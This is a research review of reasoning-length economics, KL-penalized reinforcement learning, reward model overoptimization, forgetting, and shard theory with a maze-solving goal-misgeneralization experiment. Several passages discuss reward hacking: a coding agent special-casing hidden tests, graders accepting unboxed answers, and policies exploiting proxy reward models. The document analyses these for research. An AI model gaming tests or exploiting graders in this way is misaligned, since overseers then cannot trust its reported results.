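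### A change of method

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models switch strategies. Each of its 3,000 problems listed between 3 and 16 variables that could be on or off, and the results of several trials. The model was given the logical rule, such as "the output is on only if both variables are on", and had to find the two variables it applied to. It could use brute force, checking one pair at a time against all the trials, or elimination, going through the trials and crossing out pairs that no longer fit. Elimination requires the model to keep track of every remaining pair.

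DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly used brute force when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number grew. They weren't told to save effort, and Hu and colleagues emphasize that training did not explicitly reward it. They conclude that resource rationality can emerge when models reason at length, even without such a reward.

The switch is a modest success for the account. The number of possible pairs, the number of trials and their interaction accounted for only about 16% of the variation in strategy, on a standard measure of fit. A language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Text about puzzles may also show brute force used for small cases and elimination for large ones, so the models could have learned the pattern without weighing how much computation each strategy takes.

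The XOR rule, under which the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on, was an exception. The DeepSeek models used elimination less often for it, and the Qwen models almost never did. Hu and colleagues explain that XOR rules out possibilities too slowly to justify the memory that elimination requires. But this can't be the whole explanation, because XOR eliminates pairs faster on average than the "both on" rule. Suppose there are ten variables, five of them on, and each of the 45 possible pairs is equally likely to be the right one. A trial then leaves an average of about 29 pairs under the "both on" rule (10 if the output is on, 35 if it is off) and about 23 under XOR (25 if it is on, 20 if it is off).

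Possibilities are harder to track under XOR than under the "both on" rule. Under "both on", one trial with the output on lets the model discard every variable that was off, while a trial under XOR rules out only particular pairs. The models may well have avoided elimination for that reason, but this explanation depends on how hard this tracking is for them, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Six problems on one budget

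A model solving a single problem usually has no reason to save tokens. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the model one token budget for six problems, so using tokens on one problem had an opportunity cost, in that fewer were left for the others. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the best policy for such a case, which is to abandon problems that would need too many tokens and divide the budget among the rest so that another token would gain the same amount on each.

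Each set contained three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, all from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Six leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were limited to either 20% or 80% of what they normally used on such a set. The limit was on tokens in runs where they could only write, and on actions in runs where they could use a computer and saw a running count of how many actions were left.

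Wang, Ma and colleagues also ran each problem on its own at several budget levels, five times each, and calculated which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems. This ideal division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and tied with it in the remaining one. With the small token budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 programming problems out of six, while the ideal division would have solved 1.88.

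These figures exaggerate how badly the models did. The ideal division relies on results that no agent could know in advance, and it favors lucky runs because the best budget levels were chosen from only five runs each. An equal division is a fairer standard, and with the larger token budget it beat four of the six models. But in that comparison, a problem counted as solved if any recorded success fit within a sixth of the budget, while the model itself had only one attempt.

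The effect of problem order is better evidence that the models divided their budgets badly. The order was random, yet with a token budget every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first. With the small budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. The long prompt doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because when two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

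Models may fall short of the ideal division partly because they can't easily count their own tokens. When they were given a running count of their actions, the gap was smaller in 27 of 36 comparisons, but it rarely disappeared. With the larger action budget, the most common failure in four of the six models was giving up after partial progress on a problem they could solve alone.

Some of the loss was recovered by a simple rule that the agent must look at every problem before taking a second step that counts against the budget on any of them. With the small action budget, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also helped the other two models tested. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it lowered the score in four of six cases. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a quick look at a programming problem is more informative because the agent can run tests.

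### Charging for tokens in training

Developers can also put a price on thinking during training. Oh and Gobet describe a method from 2024 by De Sabbata and colleagues, who rewarded a chain of reasoning $z$ for making the correct answer $y$ to question $x$ more probable and charged for its length:

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer, $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.002. On a hard question, 400 tokens that raise the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% add 1.39 and incur a penalty of 0.80, for a reward of +0.59. On an easy question, 100 tokens that raise it from 90% to 99% add about 0.10 and incur a penalty of 0.20, for a reward of −0.10. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on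 hard ones.

This result also suggests why other models reason too much. If training rewards only correct answers, extra tokens carry no penalty, and the resource-rational policy is to continue as long as there is any chance of improving the answer. Long reasoning on a simple sum wastes the user's money, but training did not penalize it. A resource-rational account therefore has to use the penalties that applied in training, which may differ from the costs of using the model.

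### Can a token count measure the cost?

Resource-rational analysis can explain any behavior if the theorist is free to choose the costs. The theorist need only assign a low cost to the strategy the agent used and a high cost to all the others. A utility function over whole histories can likewise be chosen to fit any behavior.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to judge 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. The models generally used far fewer tokens to judge whether a game would be fun than to judge its expected result, although fun is the vaguer question. A defender of resource-rational analysis could explain this by saying that more thought doesn't help with a vague question, but could also have explained the opposite result by saying that vague questions are harder.

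Lieder and Griffiths answer that assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes should come from evidence about the mind's actual limits. A researcher can measure how long a mental operation takes in one experiment and use that figure to predict in advance what people will choose in another.

Token counts seem well suited to this purpose because they are exact and providers charge for them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning models' generated tokens. Providers also let users choose how much a model reasons, in which case the user, not the model, weighs accuracy against cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. If a correct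 answer is worth a dollar to the user, the higher setting is worthwhile when the extra tokens cost less than about nine cents per question.

Hu and Wang call token count a coarse proxy for how much computation a model needed, since some tokens may take more processing than others. They also cite a study of models that learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. These models still wrote long chains, but the length of their chains had an average correlation of only 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they had imitated. Token counts are therefore not always comparable between models.

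Even with an exact count, researchers wouldn't know how much accuracy a model would give up to save a token, and resource-rational analysis needs this exchange rate to predict when the model will stop. De Sabbata and colleagues set the rate themselves, and the models adapted to it. In *R^3-Bench*, the shared budget set a rate that didn't depend on the models' behavior, and the models divided the budget poorly. Most studies of reasoning length don't set a rate, so researchers can estimate it only from the behavior they want to explain.

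They could avoid this by stating the reward for a correct answer and the penalty per token in the prompt. By running the same model separately at fixed reasoning lengths, they could measure how much accuracy improves with more reasoning, and so work out where the model should stop. Doubling the penalty should then shorten the reasoning by an amount the researchers can calculate beforehand.

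## Choice with an information cost, and training that stays near a starting model

In a theory related to resource-rational analysis, an agent incurs a penalty based on how far its choices move from its default behavior. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers set this penalty, so they know it before training starts.

### The price of leaving a default

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people whose observations can affect their actions only through a communication channel of limited capacity. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives a cost for changing one's behavior from three assumptions: the cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was, rarer events cost more, and a change made in two steps costs the same as one made all at once. Only a multiple of $-\log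 p$, where $p$ is the event's original probability, meets all three conditions. For example, making a one-in-four event certain costs twice as much as making a one-in-two event certain, because it can be done in two steps that each double the event's probability.

Suppose an agent would by default choose action $a$ with probability $p_0(a)$, and the action has utility $U(a)$. The agent picks new probabilities $p$ that maximize

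$$J(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - c \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and $c$ is the charge per unit of divergence. To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{U(b)/c}$$

Solving this for the utility gives $U(a) = c\ln Z + c\ln\big(p^*(a)/p_0(a)\big)$. Putting that into the objective, the terms in $p_0$ cancel and leave

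$$J(p) = c\ln Z - c\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is a KL divergence from $p^*$, so $J$ is highest when $p = p^*$. The best policy multiplies each default probability by $e^{U/c}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, an agent by default chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the first has a utility of 0 and the second 1. At a charge of 1, it should choose the second action with probability $0.1e/(0.9 + 0.1e) \approx 0.27/1.17$, or 23%. Always choosing the second action would earn 1 but incur a deduction of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, which is worse than keeping the default. At a charge of 0.25, the multiplier $e$ in the formula becomes $e^4 \approx 54.6$, and the probability rises to 86%. The agent becomes a perfect maximizer as the charge approaches zero and returns to its default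 probabilities as the charge grows.

If all the defaults are equal, this is the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1/c$. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, derives a similar formula for an agent that gives up some utility to learn about its options. The weights that replace the defaults depend on the agent's beliefs and on what it chooses to find out, so they can change when the options do. An agent that knows two options are equally good treats them as one. If the coding agent that looks for the cause of a failed test 82% of the time gained a second trick that it knew was just as good as special-casing, this model predicts it would still look for the cause 82% of the time, while the ordinary softmax rule predicts 69%.

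### A training objective with the same solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training that maximizes reward alone. The best policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This is a poor goal even when the reward is accurate, because a model that always writes the same story is not much use. Researchers have seen such training make text less fluent and less varied in translation, summarization and dialogue.

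The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, which is a pretrained model, often fine-tuned to imitate example responses. The objective is then exactly $J$, with reward as the utility and the starting model's probabilities as the defaults. Korbak and colleagues describe the solution as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in an attempt, so the formula also covers all the commands a coding agent runs.

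When psychologists apply such a model to a person, they have to hypothesize both the default and the weight on the information cost. Here the developer already has the default, which is the starting model, and sets the weight. The formula therefore provably describes what the training aims for, although a real run only approaches it. It doesn't describe how the network computes its choices. Korbak and colleagues point out that this distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The target may not capture what people want, or the training may fail to reach it.

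### Rare behaviors and old habits

According to the formula, behavior that is rare in the starting model is hard to train in. With a reward of 1 and a charge of 0.25, a behavior that starts at 10% ends at 86%, one that starts at 1% ends at 36%, and one that starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.5%.

Typical penalties for moving away from the starting model are much lower, however. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value when a program checks the answers. If that penalty applies to whole responses, the multiplier is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and the formula predicts that a behavior found in one in a billion responses should end up in nearly 99% of them. In practice it would not, because the algorithm can only reinforce attempts that it samples. With eight attempts per problem, a run would need about 125 million problems to produce one such success. At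 these penalties, rare behavior is hard to train in mainly because of sampling, which the formula leaves out.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* studied how many successful groups of attempts a run needs, using 910 training runs of small models in 13 settings. One setting added a KL penalty of 1, far above normal, and another also divided each attempt's credit by the spread of rewards in its group, as many developers do. With both changes, runs needed about as many successful groups as with neither. The paper fitted one curve to all the runs. When a setting was left out of the fit, the curve could predict it if it lay between the others, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The paper therefore presents the curve as a description of these settings, not yet as a way to predict new ones.

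The formula also implies that if two responses earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and so preserves the ratio between them. This matters when a grader gives good and bad responses the same reward. Suppose a coding agent starts out fixing a bug properly 10% of the time and special-casing the test 1% of the time, and the hidden tests accept both. With a KL coefficient of 0.25, proper fixes rise to 79% and special-casing to almost 8%. The ratio is still ten to one, but the agent now cheats about eight times as often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the more general point that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, so it keeps cheating rare only if cheating was rare in the starting model and the total change is small.

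*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) includes an accidental test of the fixed ratio. Models solving mathematics problems were supposed to box their final answers, but if there was no box, the grading program accepted the last number in the response, so a correct answer could earn the reward either way. The formula predicts that the share of correct answers with a box will stay the same, yet some runs drifted away from boxing, mainly when training was long or fast. In two runs that also rewarded length, a grader that required the box would have accepted only 16.5% and 7.7% of answers, while accuracy under the lenient grader stayed high. The length reward may have favored leaving out the box in those two runs, but it can't explain the drift in runs without it. One possible reason is that each update uses a small sample. If unboxed answers happen to do better in one batch,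 their share rises, and a weak or absent penalty does little to reverse the change.

### Pushing too far against a proxy

A reward model trained on human comparisons is only a proxy for what people want. Lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting model puts more probability on the responses the reward model scores highest, including many whose scores are too high. True quality may therefore stop rising, or even fall, while the score keeps improving.

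Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies on its comparisons, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

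$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25. Since best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, this means picking from about 1,400 responses. Picking from more would make the result worse.

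Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. They call this a true advance prediction, and the curve fit the new results, but it didn't come from the theory of information costs. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in line with $d$ during training. Simple random errors in the proxy don't explain the decline in true quality. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall, so the proxies must have made worse errors than these.

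Runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made runs stop at a shorter distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Distance can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

Training directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, produced the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so the data are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact curve.

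Developers also need to know how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, if quality is normally distributed, the gain in true quality can grow no faster than roughly $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model. The $K$ term arises because the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above average, and picking it requires a divergence of about $\ln n$. The $\ln M$ term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't help a model do better than the best of those. If this is right, ten times as much feedback justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

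In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the comparisons were noisy. The square root is therefore not well established for this proxy. The evidence for it was clearer with the larger proxies.

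Aouad and colleagues also applied the exponential formula directly, by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, and found the same pattern. This involved no training, so incomplete optimization couldn't affect the result, but the experiment also doesn't show that reinforcement learning would follow the curve.

### Resetting the default

In long runs, developers sometimes replace the default with the current model and continue training. Under the formula, each completed round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{U/c}$, so $k$ rounds at charge $c$ have the same solution as one round at charge $c/k$. In the earlier example with a charge of 1, four rounds would raise the second action's probability from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86%, the same as after a single round at a charge of 0.25.

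*FABSVer* (2026) trained models of three sizes to solve mathematics problems and check their own answers. With a fixed default, the KL divergence eventually leveled off and the reward grew more slowly. When the researchers reset the default every 273 steps, the reward kept growing and ended higher than with the fixed default at all three sizes. This fits the formula, since each reset lets the policy move further from where it began. The resets also make the original model less useful for predicting the final one.

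Resetting the reference model and lowering the penalty for moving away from it should give the same result if every round reaches its optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that divided the penalty by two in the second round, by three in the third, and so on. The resets worked better. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near responses on which the reward model was still reliable, while a lower penalty lets the policy move away from them. The two runs had the same theoretical solution but ended in different places, so at least one of them didn't reach it.

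The training reward doesn't show how close a run is to the solution either. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on long tasks with a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001. All the variants, including one with no KL penalty, earned a training reward above 0.93, but those that still acted more randomly at the end of training tended to score higher on test tasks. The study ran each variant only once, so we can't tell how much of any difference was luck.

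### Distance and forgetting

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing scores on unrelated tests, but supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with a loss of old abilities.

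Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which newer methods such as DAPO and GSPO also leave out. Without the penalty, the exponential formula no longer gives a single solution, because every policy that always succeeds is equally good. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, training still converges to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting model. The formula approaches the same policy as the weight on the KL penalty approaches zero. If a starting model gives two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time, it should give them 75% and 25% of the time after training. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model toward its training examples, even if they all use the rarer answer.

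They then tested whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting. They measured distance as the KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs instead of the trained model's. In a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the distance accounted for 71%. The 96% and 71% figures come from curves fitted to the results, but another test used a prediction made in advance. If distance determines forgetting, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the starting model should cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and in the digit task it did.

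Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the short distance to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A method that reinforced only correct attempts did about as well as one that also penalized wrong ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise found little forgetting when robot models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, and severe forgetting with supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning alone was not enough, because forgetting also returned when any of the other main parts of the method was removed.

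Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the training text separately from the rest of the training method. Small models learned to match a larger model's token probabilities, either on text they had written themselves or on the larger model's text. The source of the text made little difference to average scores on seven other tests. At the lower of two learning rates, which set the size of each update, those scores changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and at a rate five times higher they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

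This counts against on-policy text as the cause, but not necessarily against distance from the starting model, since smaller updates probably also reduce that distance. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the results. It analyzes a method in which a model writes its own text but learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information. The model gets feedback on its own text, but the copy sets the target, which is generally further from the starting model than necessary. Training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities may have the same effect, even on the small model's own text.

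Evidence is mixed on whether models forget more as they move further from their starting point. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), training on school mathematics reduced safety and helpfulness scores more as the KL divergence grew, although larger models lost less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two runs moved almost equally far, but one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. That study used a different measure of distance, so it isn't a direct test of the KL result.

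The account fits long sequences of tasks less well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% accuracy when tested right after each task, but 48.5% on the same tasks at the end. Supervised fine-tuning still caused more forgetting, with accuracy falling from 62.8% to 40.3%. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised this model's final accuracy to 52.2%, but across three model sizes the penalty consistently slowed learning and did not reliably improve final accuracy.

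Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty measures how much the model's behavior changes on the current task, while forgetting depends on how much it changes on earlier tasks. The two correlate only when the tasks are similar, which would also limit Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction. Luo and colleagues therefore discouraged changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. With this method, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left final accuracy at 56.2%, almost the same as with no protection.

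## Shard theory and the maze experiment

The KL formula gives the target probabilities for training, but doesn't specify what the network learns that produces them. According to shard theory, the network learns a collection of shards, which are context-triggered influences that past reward has strengthened, with no single goal behind them. The theory's supporters tested it on a small network that looks for cheese in mazes, and one of their predictions differed from what a maximizer would do.

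### How reward forms a shard

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. They assume that most of the cortex starts without built-in knowledge, that it learns a model of the world by predicting what comes next, and that hardwired reward circuits strengthen some of its computations.

Shard theory's main example is a baby who likes juice. When the baby first tastes juice, the sugar activates the brain's reward circuits. Genes can't specify where in the brain the idea of juice will form, so the reward circuits strengthen whatever computations came just before the taste. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests a crude rule, which is to strengthen the computations that differ from those active a moment earlier. The strengthened computations are then more likely to run when similar inputs return, such as the sight of a juice pouch. If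 they lead to juice again, they grow stronger still.

The result is a juice shard, a set of computations that activates when there are signs of juice and pushes the baby's decisions towards drinking it. Other rewards build other shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke.

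Several shards can be active at once, and Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for plans. The juice shard does whatever has made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, such as calling up a memory of juice, and doesn't have to do the planning itself. A baby with a juice shard and a shard for playing with adults may go back and forth between a bottle and an interesting visitor.

The theory doesn't specify how the bids combine. The simplest possibility is to add them up:

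$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i k_i(s)\,b_i(a)$$

Here $k_i(s)$ is how strongly situation $s$ activates shard $i$, and $b_i(a)$ is how much that shard favors action $a$. Suppose the juice shard favors reaching for the bottle by 3 and the other shard favors turning to the visitor by 2. If both are fully active and a softmax rule turns scores into probabilities, the baby reaches for the bottle 73% of the time. If someone half hides the bottle and the juice shard's activation drops to 0.3, the figure falls to 25%, although the baby could get the juice just as easily. Constant activations would amount to an ordinary set of fixed values, but in shard theory the activations change with the situation, in ways that depend on past reward.

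### Nine claims and a missing definition

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who sympathized with the theory but had doubts about every part of it, separated it into nine claims. They differ greatly in how easily an experiment could refute them:

1. Agents are well modeled as collections of shards. Researchers can test this only once they agree on what a shard is.
2. Most shards respond to concepts in the agent's model of the world and not to raw sensations. This is testable, for example by changing how juice looks without hiding that it is juice.
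3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that past reward has shaped. This is not yet testable, because the theory doesn't specify what a bid is.
4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimizes. This is testable in situations where reward and the things that came with it in training point to different actions.
5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will take control of the agent. Testing this would mean following an agent through training, with some way to identify its shards.
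6. An agent's values depend heavily on its path through training, and little on its architecture. Both halves are testable.
7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when it gets reward. This is testable by forecasting the values of agents before training them.
8. Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for AI alignment. This is a view about research strategy. If developers understood how values form, they could aim for good values directly, even with an imperfect reward function. No single experiment could refute it.
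9. The theory is a good model of how human values form. Psychology and genetics can test this. One critic argued that many values are too heritable for the theory to be right. Turner's answer to a similar objection was that mathematical skill is probably heritable too, without being hardwired, because genes can affect how well a brain region learns.

Chan complained that the theory neither defined shards precisely nor gave a procedure for finding them, and he was unsure how to identify them in a neural network or even in himself. Without a precise definition, a theorist can explain any behavior by adding a shard for it. Turner also said in 2022 that the theory did not yet make precise predictions.

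The missing definition also makes it hard to say what is new in shard theory. Chan distinguished shards from subagents, the parts in older theories of a divided mind, partly because a shard can be inactive most of the time and need not be rational. A writer who had developed one of those older theories replied that his subagents could also be inactive, and that they too competed through bids and learned from reward. Another critic thought most of the theory's true claims had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in research on the brain as a prediction machine.

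Turner informally predicted that an agent trained in mazes where the exit is always red and always on the right would acquire one tendency to go right and another to approach red things. It would act competently on either or both, depending on what it saw. The rival prediction is that the agent would run a single search, aimed at one goal, in every situation.

### A maze with two possible goals

The network in the experiment came from research on goal misgeneralization, the failure seen when the CoinRun agent ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger with the idea, in 2019, of producing this failure in a navigation task by always putting the target in the same area. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later built such a task by adapting a standard maze game. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner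 and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, so the mouse had to head toward that corner to reach it.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the resulting networks. Turner, who supervised the project, cited this network against the theorem about training-compatible goals. It has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by combining neighboring areas. It receives the whole maze at once, as a 64-by-64-pixel image, and has no memory. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

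When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right corner. In one maze it passed within three squares of the cheese on the way there. In others it stopped well short of the corner. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed these stops as exceptions. They later concluded that the network's goals were richer than those two. This conclusion fits easily with shard theory, but the theory did not predict it.

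### Questions before answers

After the first phase of experiments, but before releasing any results, the team published a list of questions for readers to answer. Readers assigned probabilities to three descriptions of the network: a single objective that it plans for, several goals that different contexts activate, or something stranger. They also estimated how far an edit to the network could reduce cheese-seeking without making the mouse much worse at reaching the corner, and how few of the network's internal values would have to change to send the mouse to a chosen square. An appendix listed ten distances and asked whether shortening each one, with the others held constant, would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

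These questions tested readers' forecasts, but the team didn't state alongside them what answers shard theory predicted. Team members had recorded predictions individually during the project. They later reported that Turner had proposed one behavioral test before the project began, to see whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after controlling for path length. By their account this was an advance prediction, though outsiders could not check it before seeing the data.

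The test can distinguish shard theory from the simplest maximizer. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of reward by 0.95. Cheese with a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 6.0$, whether it lies on the other side of a wall or far across the maze, because the discount depends only on the number of steps. Under shard theory, past reward strengthened cheese-seeking in situations where the mouse and the cheese were close together in the image. Cheese that looks close should therefore attract the mouse more, even when the path to it is just as long.

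### Does straight-line distance matter?

The team looked at decision squares, the forks where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top right. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of factors, on 8,000 random mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. The regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of the test mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would reach it.

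The predicted effect appeared, with a coefficient of −0.623 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. A one-unit increase in this distance, on the regression's scale, would lower a 69% chance of reaching the cheese to about 55%. Path length had a larger coefficient, −1.084, and the distance between the cheese and the top-right corner had the largest, −2.786.

The fourth factor was the distance from the decision square to the top-right area. The team expected the mouse to go for the cheese less often when this distance was greater, because such situations are less like training. The coefficient was instead +1.326, meaning that greater distance made cheese-seeking more likely, and the team reported being confused by this. The factor had the expected sign on its own, but removing it from the regression made the predictions noticeably worse.

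Several of these distances rise and fall together, which makes their separate coefficients unreliable. The team therefore ran a second analysis on 5,239 mazes with decision squares, where always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. The factor with the surprising sign did worse than that guess when used alone, and they dropped it as a statistical artifact. Three distances kept the same sign across many versions of the regression. Leaving out each one in turn shows how much it contributed:

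| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Without path length from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Straight-line distance and path length have a correlation of 0.886, so either can largely stand in for the other. The team also tested path length by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to take it. Similar edits for straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy.

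The team concluded that the evidence for this effect was weak, and Turner said he would no longer present it as a headline result. The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper, published later that year, makes the stronger claim that the mouse's goals are "perceptually activated" by nearby cheese, while the appendix is more tentative. Across the appendix's 13 networks, whose training areas ranged from 3×3 to 15×15 squares, the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13.

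So the theory's most distinctive prediction has only weak support. Even strong evidence for the effect would not have shown that shards caused it. An agent that wanted cheese but estimated path lengths by eye would also be drawn to cheese that looked close, and any network whose layers combine neighboring parts of an image might be too.

The two stronger effects are also compatible with a maximizer. The team described an agent that gains value at each step for being near the top-right corner and a fixed amount for being on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent might prefer cheese that is a short walk away and near the corner. The team doubted that this model would predict the mouse's behavior in detail, but had not tested it.

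### Hiding the cheese and moving it

The team then looked for the two goals inside the network. They recorded the activity about halfway through the network, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second recording from the first to get a list of 32,768 numbers they called the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the network's activity as the mouse moved reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at a decision square from 81% to 3%. The mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Using random numbers of similar size in place of the cheese vector only made the mouse's movements incoherent.

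Subtracting the vector seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location. The team first thought the vector might represent the network's overall motivation to get cheese. If it did, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but this had almost no effect. The vector also worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

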